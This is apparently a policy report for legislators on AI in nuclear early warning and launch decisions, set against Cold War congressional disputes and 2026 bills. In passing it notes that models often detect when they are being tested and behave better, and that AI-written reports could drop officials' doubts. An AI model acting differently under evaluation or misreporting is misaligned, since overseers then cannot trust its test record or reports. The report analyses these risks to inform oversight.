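His games can still reveal tendencies that might affect advice. A model that never considers a concession when it plays a leader might also leave concessions out of a list of options, though someone would have to test that. The benchmark is closer to decision support because the model has to give a recommendation. But an actual military system would have its own instructions, secret data and restricted tools, any of which could change the model's behavior.

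Neither study shows what a person would do with the advice. The airplane experiments measure that, but for a much simpler judgment. Few published studies combine the two approaches, and Jensen and colleagues call for more research on how people and models decide together.

Researchers could test whether people stay in control when software ranks three strike options for a president. They would give many officers the same crisis and options, and randomly vary the order in which the software ranked them. Suppose 20% of the officers chose option B when it was ranked last and 50% when it was ranked first. The ranking would have changed the decision of at least three officers in ten, even though each was formally free to refuse. A separate group given no ranking would show what officers choose unaided. Legislators trying to define "meaningful human control" could start by asking what share of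 officers changed their decision because of the ranking.

### Could an automated threat work?

Most research on nuclear automation is about accidents, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a government might also gain something by giving up control. Their argument comes from the theory of brinkmanship. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation and a sane leader would probably back down. If a computer will launch automatically, the leader can back down less easily, so the threat becomes more believable. The standard comparison is to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

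They tested this on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat that either left the decision to President Putin or handed it to an AI system that was already switched on. Each member of the public saw only one version of the explicit threat, while the MPs saw both. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat under Putin's control.

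| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry it out | Support for defying it | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The results differ between samples, but each contains some evidence that automation strengthens a threat. The MPs' responses are the most puzzling, because they didn't think the automated threat was more likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

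This gives some support to Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, who argue that fear of an automatic response can influence an enemy. But in the experiment the invader benefits, because people fear a nuclear attack. Automation can therefore be useful to one government while making everyone less safe, including that government. Schwartz and Horowitz say that states shouldn't adopt such systems. They also found that people saw Russia as more dangerous and were more willing to support military spending after explicit nuclear threats than after vague ones.

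The experiment probably overstates how well an automated threat would work. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would have trouble proving to its enemy. They also faced no consequences for standing firm or giving way in a survey. The MPs were less worried than the public about accidents from automation, but neither group had data on how often such a system would fail.

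Rivals may have a reason to automate even if they understand the danger, so someone drafting a launch ban has more reason to ask diplomats how to make a mutual ban believable. This also weakens any argument that Russia or China would give up automation simply because it is risky.

### From the laboratory to a command post

Experimenters can make the machine give wrong advice on purpose and compare people who saw the advice with similar people who didn't. Companies and commanders seldom can, because companies have no warning officers to test and commanders have no comparison group once all their officers use the new software. Researchers outside government can also publish their methods. Lamparth and colleagues released most of their data, and Jensen and colleagues released their scenarios and the models' answers, so a skeptical committee could pay someone else to check both.

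These results may not carry over to a real crisis, however. The advice in the airplane experiments was wrong about half the time, while warning software that the military had accepted might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who had never seen the software fail might therefore be easier to mislead than the cadets were.

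Other differences could mean that warning officers would do better than people did in the experiments. A warning officer has years of practice, written procedures and colleagues to consult, while participants in the airplane test worked alone for a few minutes. Colleagues help less, though, if they are all reading the same screen.

Nobody knows how fear would change the result. Payne suggests that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, and that models lack it. But extreme stress contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistake. Researchers with clearances could get closer to real conditions by planting false warnings in military exercises, with real officers at their usual screens. The officers would have to know that it was an exercise, because convincing them that an attack was under way could start a crisis.

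## How has Congress handled rival experts on nuclear computing before?

Congress faced rival experts in 1969, when scientists disagreed about missile defense. In November 1979, exercise data in American warning computers looked like a Soviet attack, and Congress relied largely on the people who ran the system to find out why. It faced rival experts again in 1985, when a software engineer resigned from a Pentagon panel.

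### The missile-defense hearings of 1969

An antiballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars, computers and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. In March 1969 President Nixon proposed one called Safeguard, mainly to protect Minuteman, the American land-based missile force. It reused the parts of Sentinel, a system the Johnson administration had planned against a possible Chinese attack.

In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee called no witnesses against the administration's plans, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, then set up a subcommittee that called former presidential science advisers and other veterans of weapons work. Several of them testified against the system.

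The Pentagon responded by citing experts too. When Fulbright asked Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard which independent scientists he had consulted, Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had led a White House panel on strategic weapons. Two days later Panofsky, who thought the deployment unwise, told the senators that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour.

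In 1970 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said a panel that included opponents of Safeguard had found that the equipment "will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Two of its members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to the subcommittee that the panel had not supported the Pentagon's case. The Pentagon then released the report, in which the panel said that engineers could devise a more cost-effective defense for Minuteman. The senators discovered the discrepancies by asking for names and calling those people to testify. This account comes from Primack and von Hippel, who are critics of the Pentagon but quote the transcripts and letters.

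### Five percent or twenty-five?

The best-known technical dispute was between Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned strategist who supported Safeguard, and George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst who opposed it. Both estimated what share of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise attack by the 420 to 500 large SS-9 missiles the Soviet Union might have by 1975. Wohlstetter estimated 5% and Rathjens estimated 25%.

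A simplified calculation with partly invented figures shows how easily this can happen. Suppose 500 missiles carry three warheads each, and a fifth of the 1,500 warheads never arrive. The attackers can aim two warheads at half the silos and one at the rest, or they can watch for failures and replace each failed warhead with a spare, a tactic known as reprogramming.

| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Silos surviving without reprogramming | Silos surviving with reprogramming |
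|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 24% | 17% |

In the top row, a silo with one warhead aimed at it survives 24% of the time without reprogramming, because the warhead may fail to arrive or fail to destroy it. A silo with two aimed at it survives about 6% of the time, so the average is 15%. With reprogramming, every silo receives at least one working warhead, and only 4% survive. Two competent analysts could therefore report figures close to 5% and 25% without either making an arithmetic error. Doty (1972) makes the same point in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* and remarks that the sums needed only high school mathematics.

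Wohlstetter had assumed reprogramming. The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the Pentagon and the White House, thought it possible in principle but doubted that the Soviet Union would rely on it for a surprise attack, because Soviet computers might have to calculate hundreds of flight paths within seconds. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who defended Wohlstetter, replied that he had also reached nearly the same result without reprogramming, by assuming that each missile carried more but smaller warheads. Their reply answered the charge that his case depended on one tactic, but the alternative calculation still relied on an assumption about missiles the Soviet Union had not yet built.

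Doty, a biochemist who advised the government on arms control, thought the precise survival figure mattered less than whether Safeguard would help. Supporters mostly argued that Minuteman was in danger, and opponents that Safeguard couldn't protect it. If the Soviet force stayed well below 500 SS-9s, enough Minutemen would survive without Safeguard, and if it grew well beyond that number, it would overwhelm the defense. Hoeber and McGarvey objected that the United States could enlarge Safeguard as the threat grew. That was reasonable, but senators would then have needed to know the cost of the larger system too.

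In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on the critical vote, and Safeguard survived by 51 to 50. In 1970 Senator John Stennis, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, cut the part meant to defend the whole country, and Doty credits the opponents with helping to persuade him. The Army declared Safeguard fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. By then a treaty with the Soviet Union had restricted missile defenses, so the closure doesn't prove that either side's calculations were right.

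### A professional society judges the witnesses

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, to which he belonged, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions. It had proved useful in the Second World War, when analysts worked with data from actual battles. In a report the society published in September 1971, its committee praised Wohlstetter's calculations and criticized Rathjens and several others for errors and biased assumptions.

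Doty objects that none of the six people whose conduct the committee faulted belonged to the society. It set no rules in advance, and Panofsky heard nothing about the investigation until he received the report. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), the anti-ABM scientists refused to take part, and five of the 13 council members and officers opposed publication. The federation was not a neutral source, since Goldberger was its chairman.

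Critics also objected to the substance. The committee concentrated on the danger to Minuteman and said little about whether Safeguard would work. Doty argues that it also judged the two sides by different standards. It let Wohlstetter assume reprogramming without evidence that the Soviet Union could do it. But when opponents doubted that Soviet submarines could pin Minuteman down by exploding warheads above the silos, it wanted them to examine every reasonable tactic and show that none would succeed.

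The society's journal printed letters from both sides in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, argued that statisticians may criticize a non-statistician's bad statistics. Hoeber and McGarvey complained that opponents assumed crude Soviet missiles when assessing the threat and advanced ones when assessing the defense. A legislator should watch for the same inconsistency in testimony on AI, where a witness may call a model too unreliable to help American officers but assume an adversary's model works perfectly.

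Donald Rumsfeld, then a White House counselor, congratulated the society and predicted that experts would be "considerably more careful" before committees. Doty feared that fewer would agree to testify. He proposed instead that congressional committees hire a small, balanced group of technical consultants to question witnesses and require written answers. The society reported two years after the vote, but this questioning would have exposed the assumptions behind the 5% and the 25% before it.

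Software got little attention in the debate. Doty's list of what to check in Safeguard includes its radars, its readiness and the ways an attacker could exhaust it, but not its software. In *Arguments that Count*, the historian Rebecca Slayton compares how physicists and computer scientists assessed missile defense. In her account, the leading advisers used physics to judge radars and missiles, but had no comparable method for judging large programs. Software risks got little weight until computing was an established science whose experts could speak with authority.

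### Training data and a failed chip

The next failures were in computers that the military already used. On November 9, 1979, false signs of a mass attack appeared at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician. Both say somebody fed training data into the live system by mistake.

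At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's officers saw no sign of an attack. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided the data were false because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.

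Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain the cause in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers couldn't see the mistake. Engineers later gave the test message a different format and added a display.

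The fault recurred on June 6, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The defense secretary told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that engineers had changed the program after June 3 to recognize a repeat, but that the change hadn't worked immediately. He also reported a brief incident on May 28, which the public version of the senators' report doesn't mention. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the incident remained unknown until his memorandum came to light.

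### What the senators could find out

Senator Stennis had asked Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, a Democrat and a Republican on his committee, to investigate. Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon's command center, and committee staff visited Strategic Air Command and interviewed defense officials. The senators also used a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors. They learned much from the operators, including how the officers had recognized the error, but they don't mention interviewing any computer scientist from outside the program.

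They learned that from January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor data and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Four alarms went to the next level, and none reached a missile attack conference. But nobody had kept records of false messages caused by the computers and communications equipment themselves. NORAD's spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year.

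Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had caught the error and many more steps would have come before any launch. The evidence supports that conclusion. They also asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack if stray data had come first, but didn't find an answer.

The senators blamed slow purchasing for some of NORAD's problems. The military had conceived the computer system then in use in 1968, brought it into service only in 1979, and bought it under the same rules as payroll computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reached a related conclusion and recommended freeing NORAD from any requirement to use the military's standard command computers because they didn't meet its needs.

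The auditors also kept checking after the crisis had passed. Two senators on a temporary assignment could hardly have done so for five years. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) attributed the false warnings to lax test procedures as well as a bad chip. It also informed Congress that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command center still lacked an uninterruptible power supply.

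### Could anyone trust missile-defense software?

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would have needed software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, and direct many weapons on the ground and in space. The Pentagon office in charge appointed a panel on computing for the program. David Parnas, a software engineer who had consulted extensively for the military, resigned from the panel on June 28, 1985.

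*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Engineers can describe many physical systems with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. They can often test such a system at several points and infer how it behaves in between. Software has separate states, and changing one input can send it down an entirely different path. A large program has too many states to test them all. Computer hardware also has many states, but it repeats the same small circuits, which engineers can test one by one.

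Missile defense made the problem worse. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the whole system in realistic conditions. Military programmers usually fixed software in the field, and Parnas recalled the Navy flying them to ships by helicopter. But a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. He also didn't expect artificial intelligence research to make military software reliable.

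Parnas took his case to a congressional committee in December 1985 (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). His history of military work made it harder to dismiss him as an opponent of weapons in general, and he had given up a position that paid $1,000 a day. Other panel members thought he had acted too hastily, because the panel's purpose was to look for problems and try to solve them (Los Angeles Times, *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*).

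The remaining members, who called themselves the Eastport group, included computer scientists from Princeton, Caltech and Berkeley. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concludes that technology available within several years could produce the necessary software. But it also calls battle management and communications the "paramount strategic defense problem" and rejects designing the weapons first and writing the software afterward. The members preferred a loosely coordinated system, in which separate groups of sensors and weapons could work largely on their own. Engineers could then test small parts and infer how the whole would perform.

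This was a good answer to part of Parnas's argument, since smaller programs are easier to understand and test. But successful tests of one group would reveal little about the whole system if the groups could fail together, for example because they all ran the same faulty program or a new kind of decoy fooled them all. Parnas had made a similar point about software meant to keep working when components break. He had seen it succeed only under several conditions, including that the failures were independent.

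Parnas and the Eastport group also judged success by different standards. Parnas took the president's goal literally and asked whether anyone could be highly confident that the software would work the first time. The group didn't expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they could still be useful if they intercepted enough warheads to make the Soviet Union doubt that an attack would succeed. A senator could have believed both that the software would never be trustworthy enough to make nuclear weapons obsolete and that an imperfect defense might deter an attack. The United States never built the system, so nobody can check either prediction.

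### Congress's own technical staff

Congress could get a third opinion from the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both chambers oversaw it, and its analysts consulted outside experts with opposing views. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter called a near-perfect missile defense too remote a prospect to serve as a basis for national policy. Pentagon officials asked the office to withdraw the paper, but it refused.

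In a 1988 report on the software, the office concluded that there was a significant chance the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Parnas held a similar view, but legislators now had it from their own staff, who had no stake in the program and had not resigned from it in protest. The study also fits Slayton's account, because software was by then a main subject of official advice on missile defense.

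Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers and promised to cut spending. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated work available elsewhere. The complaint about time was fair for members who faced a vote within weeks. But closing the office saved only about $20 million a year, and Congress lost a staff that had learned how to question the Pentagon's experts. The GAO and others have since taken on some of the office's work.

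### Does the same advice apply to AI?

Parnas's concern about testing still applies to warning models, but his mathematics needs some adjustment. Engineers build neural networks largely from continuous functions, which he thought easier to trust. Yet researchers have found many cases where a tiny change to an image makes a network misidentify it. A continuous function can be so steep that a correct result at one point gives little assurance about nearby points.

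The Eastport group's standard suits missile defense better than warning software, because a defense that stops half the warheads still saves lives, while a warning program that is right half the time could help start a war. A useful but imperfect program may be good enough for scheduling maintenance.

The 1980 alarms are also weaker evidence for relying on people than they seem, because the officers saw random numbers that didn't match the direct readings from the sensors. An AI model that merged those readings, as in the earlier arithmetic, might instead show them a false attack that looked coherent.

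The biggest difference today is that the government no longer owns or funds most of the technology in dispute, as it did in the Cold War. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD could have its suppliers and Air Force engineers inspect more than 3,000 wires and send the suspect chip to several laboratories. Investigators of a similar failure in a company's AI model might need access rights that the Pentagon had written into a contract or Congress into law. Outside researchers can at least test open models now, whereas they could not buy a copy of Safeguard to test.

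But government ownership of the evidence did not guarantee that Congress would see it. The Pentagon had the panel's report on Safeguard but released it only after Goldberger and Drell had testified.

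## How can legislators act when AI's abilities are uncertain?

Even if the Pentagon had released every report promptly in 1969, senators would still have had to guess how many SS-9 missiles the Soviet Union would build. Legislators writing rules on nuclear AI face several kinds of uncertainty. Engineers could check within weeks whether current models misread certain infrared images. The claim that models will never cope with an unfamiliar kind of attack is a forecast, and it matters because a warning system ordered today may not enter service for a decade. It is also hard to confirm that a program gives a false alarm less than once in a million tries, because engineers may never see one in a test.

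Witnesses tend to use "uncertainty" for several problems that Congress can't treat the same way. Congress can pay for tests to learn what current models can do, and it can set a date for revisiting forecasts about future ones. Rare failures are harder to address because more testing helps only up to a point, and testing for nuclear warning reaches that point early.

### How testimony goes out of date

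In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI learns, released a test made of unfamiliar game-like environments. Test takers have to work out for themselves how each environment works and what its goal is. People could solve all of the environments, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Two months earlier, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had stated that models would need new capabilities to succeed, including exploration, planning and memory.

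By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these ARC Prize figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Scores on the previous version of the test had risen similarly. The best models listed in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) scored 3% in May 2025, which the test's designers considered too low to be meaningful, while Astra scored 95.8% on the same version.

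Senator Slotkin introduced her bill on military AI the same month the foundation released ARC-AGI-3. At that time, a witness could have accurately told her committee that the best models were almost helpless in unfamiliar interactive settings. That testimony would have been badly wrong by December, when the House and Senate released their new versions of the defense act, and Congress still hadn't passed the law the testimony was meant to inform.

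The scores are based on how many actions a model takes to finish each level, compared with a human baseline, so a model that finishes but takes many more actions gets little credit. A score under 1% therefore didn't mean that models failed 99% of the tasks. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores came from the setup around the model, since the model was the same. A committee that hears a figure like this should ask which model produced it, when, and with what setup.

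If a witness supports a ban only because AI can't yet do the job, that argument will no longer hold once AI can. Testimony that doesn't depend on AI's current abilities stays useful for longer. David Parnas argued four decades ago that nobody could test missile-defense software in realistic conditions, and his argument still needs an answer.

Legislators could wrongly conclude from AI's rapid progress that models are ready for missile warning. A model that can learn a new game may not be able to monitor for missiles for years without a false alarm. Models also often detect that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

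### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a warning program has the same chance, p, of giving a false alarm in every trial. Its chance of completing n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 clean trials, the program might still give a false alarm as often as once in every hundred trials.

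| Failure rate that engineers want to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at ten minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 57 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

Because warning systems run continuously, even a program that fails only once in a million trials would give a false alarm about once every 19 years, if each trial represents ten minutes of watching. A single false alarm during the test would raise the number of trials needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

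Computers can run trials much faster than real time, so three million is possible, but it's hard to make the trials independent and realistic. Replaying one solar storm a thousand times only shows how the program handles that storm. If officers take part, so that the test covers the person as well as the program, a hundred crews working 2,000 hours a year would need two and a half years. Engineers have to start again with each new version unless they can show that the change makes no difference. They also have no real recordings of attacks to replay when testing whether the program would miss one.

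Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described these limits in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that if engineers know only that a program has run for ten years without failing, the chance that it will run for another ten without failing is only about even. Engineers usually know more than that. They may have proved some of the program's properties mathematically, or built similar programs before. Littlewood and Strigini thought that such evidence was worth having, but that it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

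Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing a flight program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights would take more than a century, even with 10,000 copies running at once. They also considered having several teams write the same program and deciding each output by a vote among the versions. This makes a system far more reliable if the versions fail independently, but engineers can't confirm that they do without the same impossible amount of testing.

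Programs written separately can still share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some cases were hard and people made similar mistakes on them. Two AI models trained on much the same data could share mistakes too.

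All this research predates modern machine learning, but the 3/n limit doesn't depend on what is inside the program, so it also holds for neural networks.

### Replies to the testing problem

One reply is that the standard is unfair, since nobody has shown that people fail less than once in a million times either. None of the 147 threat conferences of 1979–80 became a missile attack conference, but by the same formula, the chance of each one mistakenly doing so could have been as high as 2%. This figure is rough because the conferences weren't identical or fully independent, but it shows that a good human record proves little.

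A fairer comparison is between the new software and the system it would replace. Engineers can run both for a year, showing the officer on duty only the existing system's output. That would reveal whether the new software makes everyday errors more often, but probably not whether it could make a rare and disastrous one.

Engineers can test AI faster by concentrating on dangerous cases, but to turn the results into a failure rate, they need to know how often those cases occur. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues reported that they could test self-driving cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster by leaving out uneventful driving. Near-crashes on roads are common enough to count, but nuclear warning systems have had only a handful of known false alarms, and an enemy might choose conditions nobody has tested.

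Littlewood himself later found a partial solution. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), he and John Rushby considered a complex program backed up by one so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose about 3,000 trials without a failure show that the complex program fails at most once in 1,000 uses. Suppose also that experts check every line of the simple program and judge that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance it contains any fault. The chance that both programs fail together is then at most one in a million, even if their failures are not independent.

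In a warning system, the complex program could be an AI model, and the simple one could check whether the raw satellite data and the raw radar data each showed a detection. Officers did much the same by hand in 1980. The simple check would block false alarms that the model produced, but not those that began in the sensors. It would also block some real alarms, if a radar was broken or had not yet detected the missile. The 1-in-1,000 figure is expert opinion, and a committee should treat it that way.

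### What the experts disagree about

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, describes workshops that the think tank RAND held for specialists in AI and nuclear security. The participants fell into three camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI would become good enough at the relevant tasks to upset deterrence. "Alarmists" feared that relying on AI would lead to catastrophic mistakes. "Subversionists" thought the main danger was that an adversary would fool or hack the AI.

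Eight years later, general doubts about AI's abilities look much weaker. The complacents could still be right about particular jobs, such as finding every mobile missile launcher in a large country, because high scores on general tests don't show that a model can do that. Progress in AI has weakened the arguments of the alarmists and subversionists less, since a more capable model can still make a rare mistake or accept false data.

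Geist and Lohn also concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. If they are right, better testing would remove only part of the uncertainty. A Russian or Chinese planner who wrongly believed that American software could track every missile might still put forces on higher alert.

In a more recent survey, dozens of current and former government officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or higher (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of those surveyed serve or have served in the Defense Department, so this worry isn't confined to outside campaigners. But the 10% figure isn't based on repeated trials, and it concerns AI in general rather than a missile-warning program.

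Some of this disagreement is about the risks of waiting. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI doesn't quite do what its users want. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the strategy also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This approach is easier to defend for logistics software, where a mistake may cause a week's delay, than for nuclear warning.

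A committee can learn more from the camps by asking each what evidence would change its mind. A complacent might name a task that no model can yet do. A subversionist might accept the results of a determined attack on the system by a friendly team, and an alarmist might want to see officers catch planted errors in exercises. If a witness can't name any such evidence, the objection is probably about values rather than abilities, and no test will settle it, though it may still be a good objection.

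### Six kinds of rule

Legislators can't wait for all this evidence, so they should consider what happens under each kind of rule if their guess about AI is wrong.

| Kind of rule | Example | If AI is worse than expected | If AI is better than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Slotkin: no AI in executing a nuclear launch | The ban prevents the harm | The country forgoes the benefit until Congress changes the law |
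| Approval before use | Gillibrand: a senior official signs after testing | Reviewers may catch the problem | Use begins after a delay |
| Performance threshold | Slotkin: no more errors than trained people | Tests catch common errors but not rare ones | Use can begin once the tests are done |
| Waiver | Slotkin: one year, for some autonomous weapons | A bad system may enter service in an emergency | The secretary can relax a rule that is too strict |
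| Reporting duty | Gillibrand: companies report incidents within days | Congress finds out after the failure | Nothing blocks the benefit |
| Expiry date | Gillibrand: some permissions end after three years | The mistake lasts a limited time | The Pentagon has to ask again |

Slotkin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), allows no waiver for its nuclear ban. The summary in the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) explains that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits" of AI. This justification doesn't depend on any benchmark, so rapid progress in AI can't undermine it. The ban's drawbacks are also easy to judge, because few experts want software to launch nuclear weapons. The drawbacks of a flat ban grow quickly when it covers warning or communications, where many experts expect AI to help.

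### Better than a person?

Slotkin's bill lets the secretary of defense waive its restrictions on certain autonomous weapons for up to a year, and renew the waiver. The secretary must first certify that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system's chance of acting against the commander's intent doesn't exceed "the documented error rate of trained human operators" doing the same work in the same conditions. The secretary can't delegate the decision and must notify Congress within five days, with test results.

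Comparing AI with people is sensible for common errors. If trained operators misidentify 2% of targets, a system that handled 150 realistic and independent cases without a mistake would meet the standard at 95% confidence. The comparison is also better than writing a fixed number into the statute, because Basumallik and colleagues warn that such a number could soon be out of date and hard to change.

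The bill doesn't apply this test to nuclear weapons, and it would work badly there. The documented rate at which American officers have mistaken a false alarm for an attack and launched is zero. Read literally, the standard would require a program to be perfect, which no number of trials could show. If a lawyer instead used the highest rate consistent with the human record, such as the 2% calculated from the 1979–80 conferences, a dangerous program could pass. Equal error rates also don't show whether mistakes happen together. Two posts running the same model are likely to be wrong at the same time, while officers at different posts may make mistakes at different times.

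Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft disagreed about the waiver. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills "very strict". John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict said Congress should have to vote for a system before the Pentagon uses it when civilians could die. Gillibrand's bill requires such a vote for autonomous weapons outside its listed exceptions. A vote makes members take responsibility, but most of them would rely on the Pentagon's account of the tests.

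### Who checks before the system goes live?

The approval process that Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Congress requires approval from an official who ranks at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The department must first test the system in realistic conditions and document how it fails. The department must also have a fallback for when the system breaks down. The armed services committees get notice 15 days before a new category of use begins, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

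It is unclear whether missile warning would go through this process. The bill defines a "high-consequence" use to include anything relating to nuclear command, control and communications. But the list of categories that the secretary must designate omits warning, although it includes nuclear targeting and launch. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding warning to the list.

Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association likes the bill's approach because the Pentagon would have to justify each new tool. Approval also suits a changing technology, since officials would assess each system as it is when they sign rather than as a witness described it years earlier. But they need staff to check these systems. Citing a GAO audit, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible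 use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. The department's main weapons-testing office may also lose most of its budget. An under secretary could therefore follow the approval process correctly with very little evidence about the system.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and for simulated attacks on the software and its users together. These tests would provide better evidence of how people and software fail together under strain, but there would be too few of them to measure the rate of one-in-a-million failures. The memo also recommends giving the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that makes decisions about the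 arsenal. The council has deep nuclear knowledge but no member whose main job is AI.

### Reports, expiry dates and money

Reporting duties are the easiest rules to pass because they don't prohibit anything. Gillibrand's bill would give companies 72 hours to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. The secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress. But the duty covers makers of large models that the secretary designates, so a contractor that built a small classifier for missile warning might not have to report. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would suit warning software better. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed its own AI incident reporting program in the same draft as a framework for deploying models rapidly.

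Reports to Congress also have to be accurate. Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to generate them (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). That is fine if an official who knows the program checks every line. But if the model left out an official's doubts, Congress might never learn of them. For nuclear systems, legislators could ask for the raw incident records as well as the summary.

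Congress is often too busy or divided to act, so it matters whether a law puts an expiry date on a permission or on a ban. Under Gillibrand's bill, permission for a specially approved autonomous weapon ends after three years unless Congress renews it. An expiring ban would instead allow the software if Congress did nothing. For nuclear warning, an expiring permission would force a new review of a system whose software had probably changed several times. But if the Pentagon had already scrapped the older equipment, members might feel they had no choice but to renew.

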